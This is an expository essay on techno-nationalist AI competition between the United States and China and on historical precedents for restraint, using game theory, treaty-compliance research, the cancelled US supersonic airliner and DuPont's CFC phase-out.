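# Techno-nationalist competition and the precedents for accepting limits on power or profit

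## Techno-nationalism and why rivals find it hard to hold back

Techno-nationalism is the view that a country's security and standing depend on its own technological lead. The term also covers policies based on this view, such as subsidies for domestic industry, barriers against foreign buyers and rules that keep advanced technology away from a rival. A government that holds this view has a reason to avoid restraint, which means choosing not to build, use or sell something despite having the ability and a reason to do so. Yet states have scrapped weapons and companies have stopped making profitable products, with or without an agreement with a rival. These precedents now have a practical use because the United States and China are competing for power through artificial intelligence (AI), and their companies are competing to make money from it.

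### Where the term came from

The idea is much older than the word. Reinert's *Industrial Policy and National Security* (2025) traces it to the German economist Friedrich List, who wrote in 1841 that "Power is more important than wealth". He reasoned that a powerful nation can open up new sources of wealth and keep the ones it has, while a feeble nation loses both. Officials in Japan took up List's ideas in the 1870s and built industry around the army. The political scientist Richard Samuels, whom Reinert quotes, concluded that this military techno-nationalism "destroyed the state and nearly the nation itself".

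Americans began using the term "techno-nationalism" when Japan was starting to overtake them. According to the Cato Institute, American producers' share of the open market for computer chips fell from 60 percent in 1975 to under 50 percent in 1985, while Japan's share doubled to 40 percent. Then the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild, an American chipmaker whose parts went into the communication systems that control nuclear missiles. The secretaries of defense and commerce asked the White House to block the sale, and Fairchild called it off under that pressure. The legal scholar Robert Reich described the episode as techno-nationalism in a 1987 essay. Park (2022), in *The Review Article on Technonationalism*, credits Reich with the first use of the term, while Reinert more cautiously calls it one of the first. Reich himself did not share the attitude, and argued in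 the Los Angeles Times' *Biting Hands That Feed Us* (1991) that foreign money added to American problem-solving might leave Americans better off.

Sylvia Ostry and Richard Nelson widened the term "techno-nationalism" in 1995. In Park's account, they used it to explain why the United States, France, Japan and Germany all favoured their own firms in industries where a technical lead brings market power. Park objects that this broader use loses the term's link to security and makes it hard to tell from ordinary protectionism. Feigenbaum keeps that link in *In Asia, Disruptive Technonationalism Returns* (2019), which describes technonationalists as people who see technology as fundamental to national security and "take on faith that economic policies must have strategic underpinnings".

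Techno-nationalists assume that the countries that invent the most will prosper the most. The historian David Edgerton (2008), in *Nations*, disputes this with several cases. Italy overtook Britain in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research and development. The Soviet Union spent as large a share of its income on research as the United States did in the late 1960s, and had the largest research workforce in the world soon after, but developed little new industry as a result. Germans invented the petrol-driven car, but by 1914 the United States dominated its production. Edgerton argues that countries get most of their technology from abroad, so what a nation uses depends only loosely on what it invents. In his view, the United States after 1945 was an exception from which analysts wrongly generalized.

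If Edgerton is right, a country that holds back from inventing something loses less than techno-nationalists suppose, because it can often buy or copy the invention later. But the evidence concerns economic growth, and we can infer little from it about a weapon or a code-breaking method that is valuable because the rival doesn't have it. A government that fears such a technology may also try to stop the sharing on which Edgerton's argument depends. The criticism therefore weakens List's claims about wealth much more than those about power.

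### American and Chinese policy

Western analysts, Edgerton notes, mostly apply the term "techno-nationalism" to Japan and China, though nearly every country has had its own version. The current American version is explicit. Republicans and Democrats agree that the country must not lose the AI race, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip for running AI models, but relented within months. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an order that tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times'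 *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, describes AI as a field born in the United States and America as "once again pushing the technological frontier forward". SI covers the same systems that federal law already defined as AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported, so the new name does not imply a particular level of ability.

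China set its ambition earlier, in July 2017, when its State Council announced the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) recounts that some Americans took this as the start of a new technological competition. In 2018 President Xi Jinping ordered China to take the high ground in core AI technologies. Chinese statements from 2025 and 2026 leave more room for safety. China presented a national network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025, and in September 2026 it published a governance framework that supports sharing information about risks across borders. Around the Washington summit that month, Xi stressed that both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control, while Trump preferred to leave its development largely as it was. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not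 yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They may be right, but China's leaders deliberate in private, and outsiders have to infer their intentions from what they publish.

### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up in a race that neither wants. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Each step makes sense to the state that takes it, but after several steps both are less safe than when they began.

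American export controls on chips, which forbid their sale abroad or require a licence for it, fit the pattern fairly well. Washington introduced them in October 2022 to keep advanced computing power from China, which it regarded as a danger. By May 2025 China had retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, and Huawei was trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain at home. Each of these moves gives American officials another reason to want controls. Paul Triolo describes the worst outcome of this escalation in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025): if Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to a decisive form of AI, running on chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan in ways it would not otherwise have considered.

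Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI makes the two kinds of preparation hard to tell apart, since the same model can find a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. Rendall and colleagues add that states cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree widely about who is ahead. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. Some analysts fear that it could locate hidden submarines and so undo nuclear deterrence, but the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could prevent even a superintelligence from finding them.

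All of this assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. Triolo, a severe critic of the controls, describes the leading Chinese AI developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. Someone who thinks that Beijing, or Washington, wants dominance will not see the rivalry as a tragic misunderstanding, and will expect that government to exploit a reassuring gesture.

### Two games

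Distrust makes it hard for rivals to hold back, but they may fail to do so even if they understand each other perfectly. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows why. Each side chooses whether to hold back or race without knowing what the other will do. Suppose a side scores 5 if it races while the other holds back, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. The table lists side A's score first.

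| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Promising to hold back does not help, because if B believes A's promise and holds back, A can get 5 by racing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, gives the game a military setting. A defence minister is negotiating with a rival over autonomous weapons. If both sides keep to a limit, they stay at rough parity, but the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to it.

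If racing alone brings 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the product is dangerous to whoever builds it, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. A side that expects the other to hold back now prefers to hold back too, because it gets 3 rather than 2. A side that expects the other to race still prefers to race, because it gets 1 rather than 0. With these scores, holding back is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Talking can give the players some of the confidence they lack, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma reassurance alone achieves nothing.

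Which game two rivals are playing depends on what they think winning is worth, and people who study AI disagree about that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, which puts them nearer the stag hunt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) sets up a bleaker case, in which two reckless players each get 2 points per round and two careful players each get 1. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and it leaves the players nothing to bargain about. The dilemma returns only when the experiment adds a risk of disaster that builds up over the race. Over the whole game, two players who are always careful can expect 59 points each, while two who are always reckless can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual care is therefore better for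 both once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, but players who put the risk at 5 percent would see no reason to sign an agreement.

### When a repeated bargain holds

Real rivals choose repeatedly whether to race or hold back. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every period and agree to hold back, on the understanding that if either catches the other cheating, it will race from then on. Let T be the score for cheating alone, R the score when both hold back, and P the score when both race. Let d be the weight each side gives to the next period compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a point next period is worth 0.9 of a point today, and a point in the period after that is worth 0.81. Let k be the number of periods that pass before the other side discovers the cheating and responds.

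A side that keeps the bargain gets R in every period. Weighted and added up, that comes to

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A side that cheats gets T for k periods and P in every period afterwards:

T(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + d^k P / (1 − d).

Keeping the bargain pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiply both by (1 − d), which is positive, and the condition becomes

R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + d^k P.

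Gather the terms in d^k on one side to get d^k(T − P) ≥ T − R, and divide by T − P:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a cheater gains in each period over an honest partner, and the bottom is how far the cheater's score falls after discovery. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. If d is 0.9, then d^6 is about 0.53 and d^7 about 0.48, so the bargain survives if the other side finds the cheating within six periods, but not if it takes seven. In total, honesty is worth 30 points, compared with 28.7 for six periods of undetected cheating and 30.9 for seven.

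Small changes can sharply reduce the delay that rivals can tolerate. If they are less patient, with d at 0.8, they can tolerate only three periods. If d stays at 0.9 but the prize for cheating alone rises from 5 to 9, they can tolerate only two. This is why arms controllers care so much about verification, the means by which one party finds out whether another is keeping a limit. Inspectors can shorten the delay, k, even though they can't change a rival's patience or ambitions.

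The formula also assumes that cheating is discovered while the honest side can still push the cheater's payoff back down to P. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower in AI, drops that assumption. In its game, a country that breaks out before its rival finds out wins permanently and can't be punished afterwards. If a limit covers something of that kind, patience doesn't protect the agreement, and cheating has to be detected before the breakout.

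Meeting the condition makes the bargain possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to race, racing is still the best choice for both. Quick detection and patience turn the repeated prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt, where each side must still trust the other to hold back.

### Power and profit

The scores so far could stand for missiles or dollars, but the difference matters because power is relative. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If that multiple is one and both states give up ten units of capability, the gap between them stays the same and neither loses any security. A state that gives up ten units alone loses ten units of security. A limit on power can therefore have little effect on either state's security when it binds both equally, but greatly weaken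 a state that accepts it alone.

Profit works differently from power. A company that forgoes a sale loses the money whether or not its competitor does the same, but it can often absorb the loss, pass it on to customers or recover it elsewhere. Its government can also impose one rule on the whole industry, so that nobody loses customers by obeying. No authority can impose such a rule on the United States and China. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (2026), Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution in India describes both AI companies and governments as stuck. A company that delays a model may lose users and investors to its competitors, and a government that could slow all its companies at once fears giving another country the lead.

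In practice the two are hard to separate, partly because companies find the language of national power useful. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined US congressional hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, and found that industry witnesses often presented competition between countries as a fact lawmakers had to work around. One chief executive cautioned them against adopting regulations that China had put in place. Such witnesses may well be sincere, but they also stand to gain from lighter rules. Governments mix the two as well. *Techno-Nationalism* (2024) recounts how South Korea paroled Samsung's vice-chairman from a bribery sentence in August 2021, during a global chip shortage, and how its president justified the release as being in the national interest.

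A single rule can limit both power and profit. The American chipmaker Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, keeping it just within earlier US limits. When the US government banned the chip's sale to China, Nvidia lost a market and China lost a supply of computing power. The government was choosing power over its own industry's profit. Triolo puts the cost of the wider chip controls to companies around the world at hundreds of billions of dollars.

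## How to judge whether a past case was real restraint

Washington relented on the H20 ban within months, so the episode is poor evidence that a government will keep a costly limit. Many older cases that people cite as precedents have weaknesses of their own. A state that abandons a weapon it could not get to work has held nothing back, and neither has a company that drops a product nobody would buy. Four questions help to tell restraint from failure or lack of interest:

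1. Could the actor have gone ahead?
2. Did it have reason to want to?
3. What did it give up, compared with what it would probably have done otherwise?
4. Did the limit hold when keeping it became costly?

Restraint requires both the ability and a motive to do what was given up, and both come in degrees. A government may be able to build only a poor version of a technology, or may want it for prestige while doubting its use. It is harder to establish how much the actor gave up, because nobody can observe what it would otherwise have done. Historians have to estimate that from plans, budgets and the behaviour of similar actors. The size of the sacrifice matters because a limit that holds when there is little to gain from breaking it may fail when there is more to gain.

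### A list of 160 candidates

While researching AI strategy at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, declined to develop or later abandoned a technology. He published the list online as work in progress. It covers limits that actors chose alone, coordinated with others or had imposed on them by outsiders. Maas scored each case on how strong the restraint was and how far its lessons might apply to advanced AI. He calls the scoring subjective and says many of the cases need much more analysis, so the list is a set of leads to follow up.

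In the essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas proposes several reasons why technologies were delayed or left unused. Some came late because nobody had noticed the opportunity, such as the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733 after five thousand years of weaving. English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. Bureaucratic infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme. Early investment in one line of research could also hold back another, and Maas suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have lost decades this way.

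In other cases, governments decided to stop. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built.

Some of these cases fail the tests immediately. Weavers could not have declined an invention that nobody had thought of. It is unclear whether Teller's bomb was forgone out of restraint, since it is hard to name a target that would have needed it. Readers have disputed electric cars most sharply. Electric cars held as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. One objection is that petrol cars won because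 they were better, as batteries stored too little energy. The two explanations arguably overlap, because electric cars seemed feminine partly owing to their short range and lack of a hand crank. But this overlap makes the case a weaker precedent, since drivers who buy the car that takes them further are not showing restraint.

Maas accepts part of this criticism. He writes that in some cases the actors stopped because the technology looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure in "a few cases". He wants people to study restraint on advanced AI as a backup, but he does not conclude that the world should hold back. He allows that restraint may be undesirable and its prospects poor.

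AI Impacts, a research group, looks only at technologies that people resisted despite a large incentive, and tries to estimate the size of that incentive. It estimates that some countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by resisting nuclear power. It puts the loss from resisting vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19. These ranges are wide, but even a rough estimate makes it harder to present a lack of interest as restraint.

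### Which cases people remember

Any such list also depends on which cases people know about. Maas thinks the historical record makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember frightening new weapons and failed arms treaties, while a weapon that nobody built ends up in a footnote or a classified file. Hindsight can also hide restraint, because people easily assume that a technology left unbuilt for decades could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance.

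Other biases make restraint look more common than it was. Someone looking for precedents will start with the famous successes, such as the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Failed talks and limits that quietly lapsed attract less notice. Officials who cancel an expensive failure also have a reason to describe the cancellation as a sacrifice.

These biases don't cancel out, because the missing files make the number of cases too low, while the fame of the successes makes the success rate look too high. A list like Maas's can therefore show that restraint is possible and suggest what helped, but we can't use it to estimate how often restraint works, because nobody knows how many times somebody seriously considered holding back.

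### Treaties that ask for little

Treaties leave better records. By the early 1990s, Abram and Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and Ronald Mitchell had concluded from them that states mostly keep their agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They blamed most lapses on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation, technical help and openness instead of sanctions.

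Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but dispute what this shows about cooperation. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play. States can likewise choose easier commitments, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

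Downs and his co-authors ask about a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. To show why deep agreements are difficult, they model two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each country answers cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Larger cuts need longer punishment, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. If the countries value the next period at 0.95 times the present one, even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

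Both rounds of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced limits that the United States and the Soviet Union could fully obey while arming roughly as they had planned. SALT I froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under way. SALT II left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

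Mitchell's study of oil tankers is a good counterexample for scholars who credit treaties with changing behaviour. From 1954 an international rule limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but for over two decades tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 negotiators changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water. Nearly every owner installed them, even though they cost money and took up cargo space. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem partly right. Detention gave owners a reason to comply, but it worked because an inspector can see whether a ship has a separate tank, whereas a discharge in mid-ocean leaves little to inspect.

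*Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) describes a revival of research into whether international law matters, a question that realists, who explain what states do by their power and interests, had pushed aside for decades. Downs and colleagues concede that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A treaty that requires little at first might still help such ideas spread, but a high rate of compliance can't show that it did. One has to compare the treaty with what its members were already planning.

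### Whether treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) avoids the orchestra problem by measuring whether treaties changed what they were meant to change, such as trade flows or human rights practices. Steven Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the epidemiologist Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, adds that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

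The studies measured things as different as child labour and trade flows, so the team put the results on one scale by converting each to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. But on this scale, a small effect measured with a lot of data can score as high as a large effect measured with little. A published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the comparisons by policy field and by enforcement in advance, which makes it less likely that the team picked out striking results afterwards.

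Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. They found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies associating it with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

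Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. This supports the depth argument of Downs and colleagues, though a state may agree to sanctions only when it already intends to comply, in which case the intention would explain the better results. Trade treaties worked whether or not they provided for enforcement, but this may not count against the argument, because a trading country can retaliate with its own tariffs even if the treaty has no enforcement clause. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the disputes it took to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

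The studies also found larger effects soon after signing. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiation itself may change behaviour, which is close to what the Chayeses believed. The pattern could also mean that governments behave well while people are watching and revert later.

The synthesis is a good reason to distrust treaties that rely on goodwill, but it is weaker evidence about rivals bargaining over power. It left out bilateral treaties, including SALT and most other nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Some fields also had few rigorous studies, so a treaty with no measured effect may still have had one. Poirier says treaties among fewer than about five countries seem to do better, perhaps because their members already think alike.

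### The American supersonic airliner

In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, while Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with theirs. The American programme had begun as a response to foreign competition. Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde, and in 1963 Pan American, then a leading American airline, took options on six. President Kennedy promptly committed federal money to a faster aircraft to maintain the nation's "lead in long-range aircraft". *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of the programme, compares this to the arms race. Officials seemed to realize the technology was premature but saw no way out of the competition.

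The United States could probably have built a supersonic airliner, though not the one Kennedy described. He wanted an aircraft of 350,000 pounds that cost no more to operate than ordinary jets. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, then found the machinery too heavy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settled for an aircraft of 750,000 pounds, which would also make a louder sonic boom, the explosive sound people hear when the shock wave from a supersonic aircraft reaches them. Kennedy's proposal had limited the boom's pressure to 1.5 pounds per square foot while cruising and 2 while accelerating. The new design would produce about 2 while cruising and 3.5 while accelerating.

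The government already knew how people reacted to much weaker booms. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot. Afterwards 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had filed claims for broken glass and plaster.

Washington wanted the aircraft mainly for prestige, jobs and exports. Profit was doubtful from the start. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969. One found that the threat from Concorde was not materializing, and the other, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, advised him to end the programme. Nixon went ahead, saying, "I want the United States to continue to lead the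 world in air transport."

Congress approved the money that year by a wide margin, as it had before. In 1970 the House of Representatives approved it by only 176 votes to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it. The House turned against the programme in March 1971. The Senate then refused by 51 votes to 46 to restore $134 million for two prototypes (League of Conservation Voters, *1971 Scorecard Vote*, 1971). *Senate Defeats SST*, a news report from the next day, describes Nixon lobbying undecided senators until the vote.

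Cost alone can't explain the reversal, because the economic case had been weak for eight years and Congress had kept funding the project. Public attention was the new factor, and noise attracted it first. William Shurcliff, who helped run a particle accelerator, and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. Garwin told Congress that one of the new airliners would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. Noise also weakened the business case, because many of the FAA's forecasts assumed supersonic flight over land, which the administration felt obliged to rule out in 1969.

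Fears for the atmosphere came later. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired the government's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that 500 supersonic airliners might in time increase the water vapour in the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100 percent and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The science was unsettled, and researchers soon worried more about nitrogen oxides than about water vapour. But Train's government post made the danger hard to dismiss as a scare story. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money, and that expert testimony about the poor economics settled the matter. This explanation fits the votes if concern about noise and ozone led members to examine economic figures they had long ignored.

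Prestige was the main argument on the other side, but it had become less persuasive. In 1963 Soviet successes in space alarmed Americans, but by 1970 the Vietnam War had made many of them sceptical of appeals to prestige. Nixon still made the argument after he lost the Senate vote, which his *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (1971) called a severe blow to American leadership in aerospace.

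How much the country gave up is less certain. It lost two prototypes, the nearly one billion dollars already spent, and a chance at a fleet that might never have covered its costs. Congress had ended only the federal funding, so Boeing could have continued with private money, but it didn't. This suggests that the country mostly sacrificed prestige. If Congress had voted to keep funding the project, the likely result would have been a few more years of subsidy and perhaps a small fleet that airlines did not want.

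The decision survived its first challenge within weeks. On 19 May 1971 the Senate voted 58 to 37 to strike out another $85.3 million for the airliner (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*). Congress would have faced a harder test if Concorde had taken customers from Boeing, but no airline outside Britain and France ever bought one. We therefore don't know whether Congress would have kept to its decision while a rival profited. The case is good evidence that a democracy can drop out of a prestige race when the rewards look doubtful, but weak evidence that it would give up something it badly needed.

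A related limit lasted much longer. In the early 1970s the FAA banned civil aircraft, including Concorde, from flying supersonically over American land. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced an order to repeal the ban so that American companies could "dominate supersonic flight once again". In July 2026 the FAA proposed a replacement, which DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) describes as the end of a 53-year prohibition. The proposed rule would limit sonic booms to 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level, about an eighteenth of what Boeing's airliner would have produced while cruising.

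## Why DuPont accepted a ban on its own product

The American chemical company DuPont gave up an established product, unlike Congress, which gave up a supersonic airliner that had never flown. DuPont had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for decades under the name Freon, and they still brought in about $600 million a year. They cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, blew bubbles into plastic foam and cleaned circuit boards. In a study of the ethics of the company's strategy, Smith (1998) reports that in 1985 DuPont held half of the American market and 27 percent of the world market, more than any other maker. But CFCs made up only 2 percent of its sales, so a ban threatened one division rather than the whole company.

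### From opposition to a phase-out

In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. DuPont asked regulators to wait two or three years for more research, which it helped fund, and promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health.

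In 1975 Johnson Wax, a consumer goods company and DuPont customer, announced that it would take CFCs out of its sprays. Others followed, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business. European governments rejected a ban, and their producers kept selling. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report an estimate that DuPont and the other American makers lost 20 percent of the world market because the United States acted alone. This also left them with idle factories, which kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade.

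When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to restrict other uses too, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group that opposed the proposal and argued that any further controls should be international. The scientific case for controls then seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 percent, but its reports of 1982 and 1983 lowered the figure to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont had been spending $3 million to $4 million a year on substitutes and had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs, and it now stopped spending on them.

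In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was to blame. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September the company announced its support for a worldwide limit. DuPont still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions, but it argued that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth, and might not be able to for decades, so it would be prudent to limit emissions in the meantime. It added that substitutes could be on sale in roughly five years if companies were given an incentive.

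Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but opposed deeper cuts. When senators asked it in early 1988 to stop making CFCs, it replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify severe cuts. Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists whose only industry member was DuPont's McFarland, reported that ozone had thinned by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Aircraft measurements had already linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported that the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, cited the panel's findings in a letter to one of the senators but gave no timetable.

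### Profit, regulation or evidence

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont accepted the ban mainly because it expected substitutes to be a better business than CFCs. The two most common CFCs were commodities that it could sell only at a discount. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. Buyers could afford the higher price because coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But nobody would pay it while CFCs were on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

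Smith dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, so it cannot explain why the company backed a ban in 1986, although a popular account says it does. DuPont's research budget also suggests that the company did not have the secret breakthrough European producers suspected. Until 1988 it spent less than half as much on substitutes, as a share of sales, as it did on research in general. The budget rose to the company's average only after governments had signed the treaty. DuPont therefore probably had not secured a lead over its competitors in advance, though it may well have expected to win the race for substitutes once a treaty started one.

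There is more direct evidence that DuPont feared US-only rules. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on its own finding that CFCs were dangerous. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts that the settlement committed the agency to a decision on domestic production by 1986. The group has an interest in crediting its own lawsuit, but the company's behaviour also suggests that it feared such rules. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first, and the September statement asked that any new American rules be consistent with international agreements. DuPont had already seen how a US-only ban affected its sales.

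The evidence on ozone best explains why DuPont acted when it did in 1988. The company refused a phase-out on 4 March and announced one less than three weeks later, though neither the market nor the law had changed in between. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Even so, its managers knew that the panel's report would bring tighter rules, and one vice-president warned that competitors would take the credit if DuPont did not announce first. The documents also suggest that DuPont wanted a treaty because it expected American rules, and that substitutes made the treaty affordable and perhaps profitable.

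DuPont gave up little by accepting the ban, though it could have kept making CFCs and its customers wanted them. The company wrote in 1992 that stopping production "would have no meaningful impact on our financial results". It kept making some CFCs until at least 1995, partly because the US government asked it to so that old equipment could keep running. It also made less profit than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices and restricted some of the early substitutes, which still harmed ozone a little. Electronics manufacturers bought no substitute because they found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning.

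### How the treaty made joining worthwhile

DuPont's change of position helped the American government press for a treaty, but if other countries had ignored the treaty, production would only have moved there. The Montreal Protocol addressed this problem in several steps.

1. **The cuts were gradual.** Members froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level in 1989, and had to cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by half from 1998. They could tighten the schedule as the science changed. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own date to the end of 1995.
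2. **Members stopped trading with outsiders.** A year after the treaty took effect, they had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. Bans followed on exports to those countries and on imports of goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.
3. **Nobody had to go first.** The treaty took effect only once at least eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which happened in time for 1 January 1989.
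4. **Poorer countries got more time.** A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each cut by ten years.
5. **Richer countries later paid.** India was planning to expand its production and at first stayed out, as did China. Developing countries pointed out that industrial ones consumed more than 80 percent of all CFCs. In 1990 the industrial countries set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, with $160 million for three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

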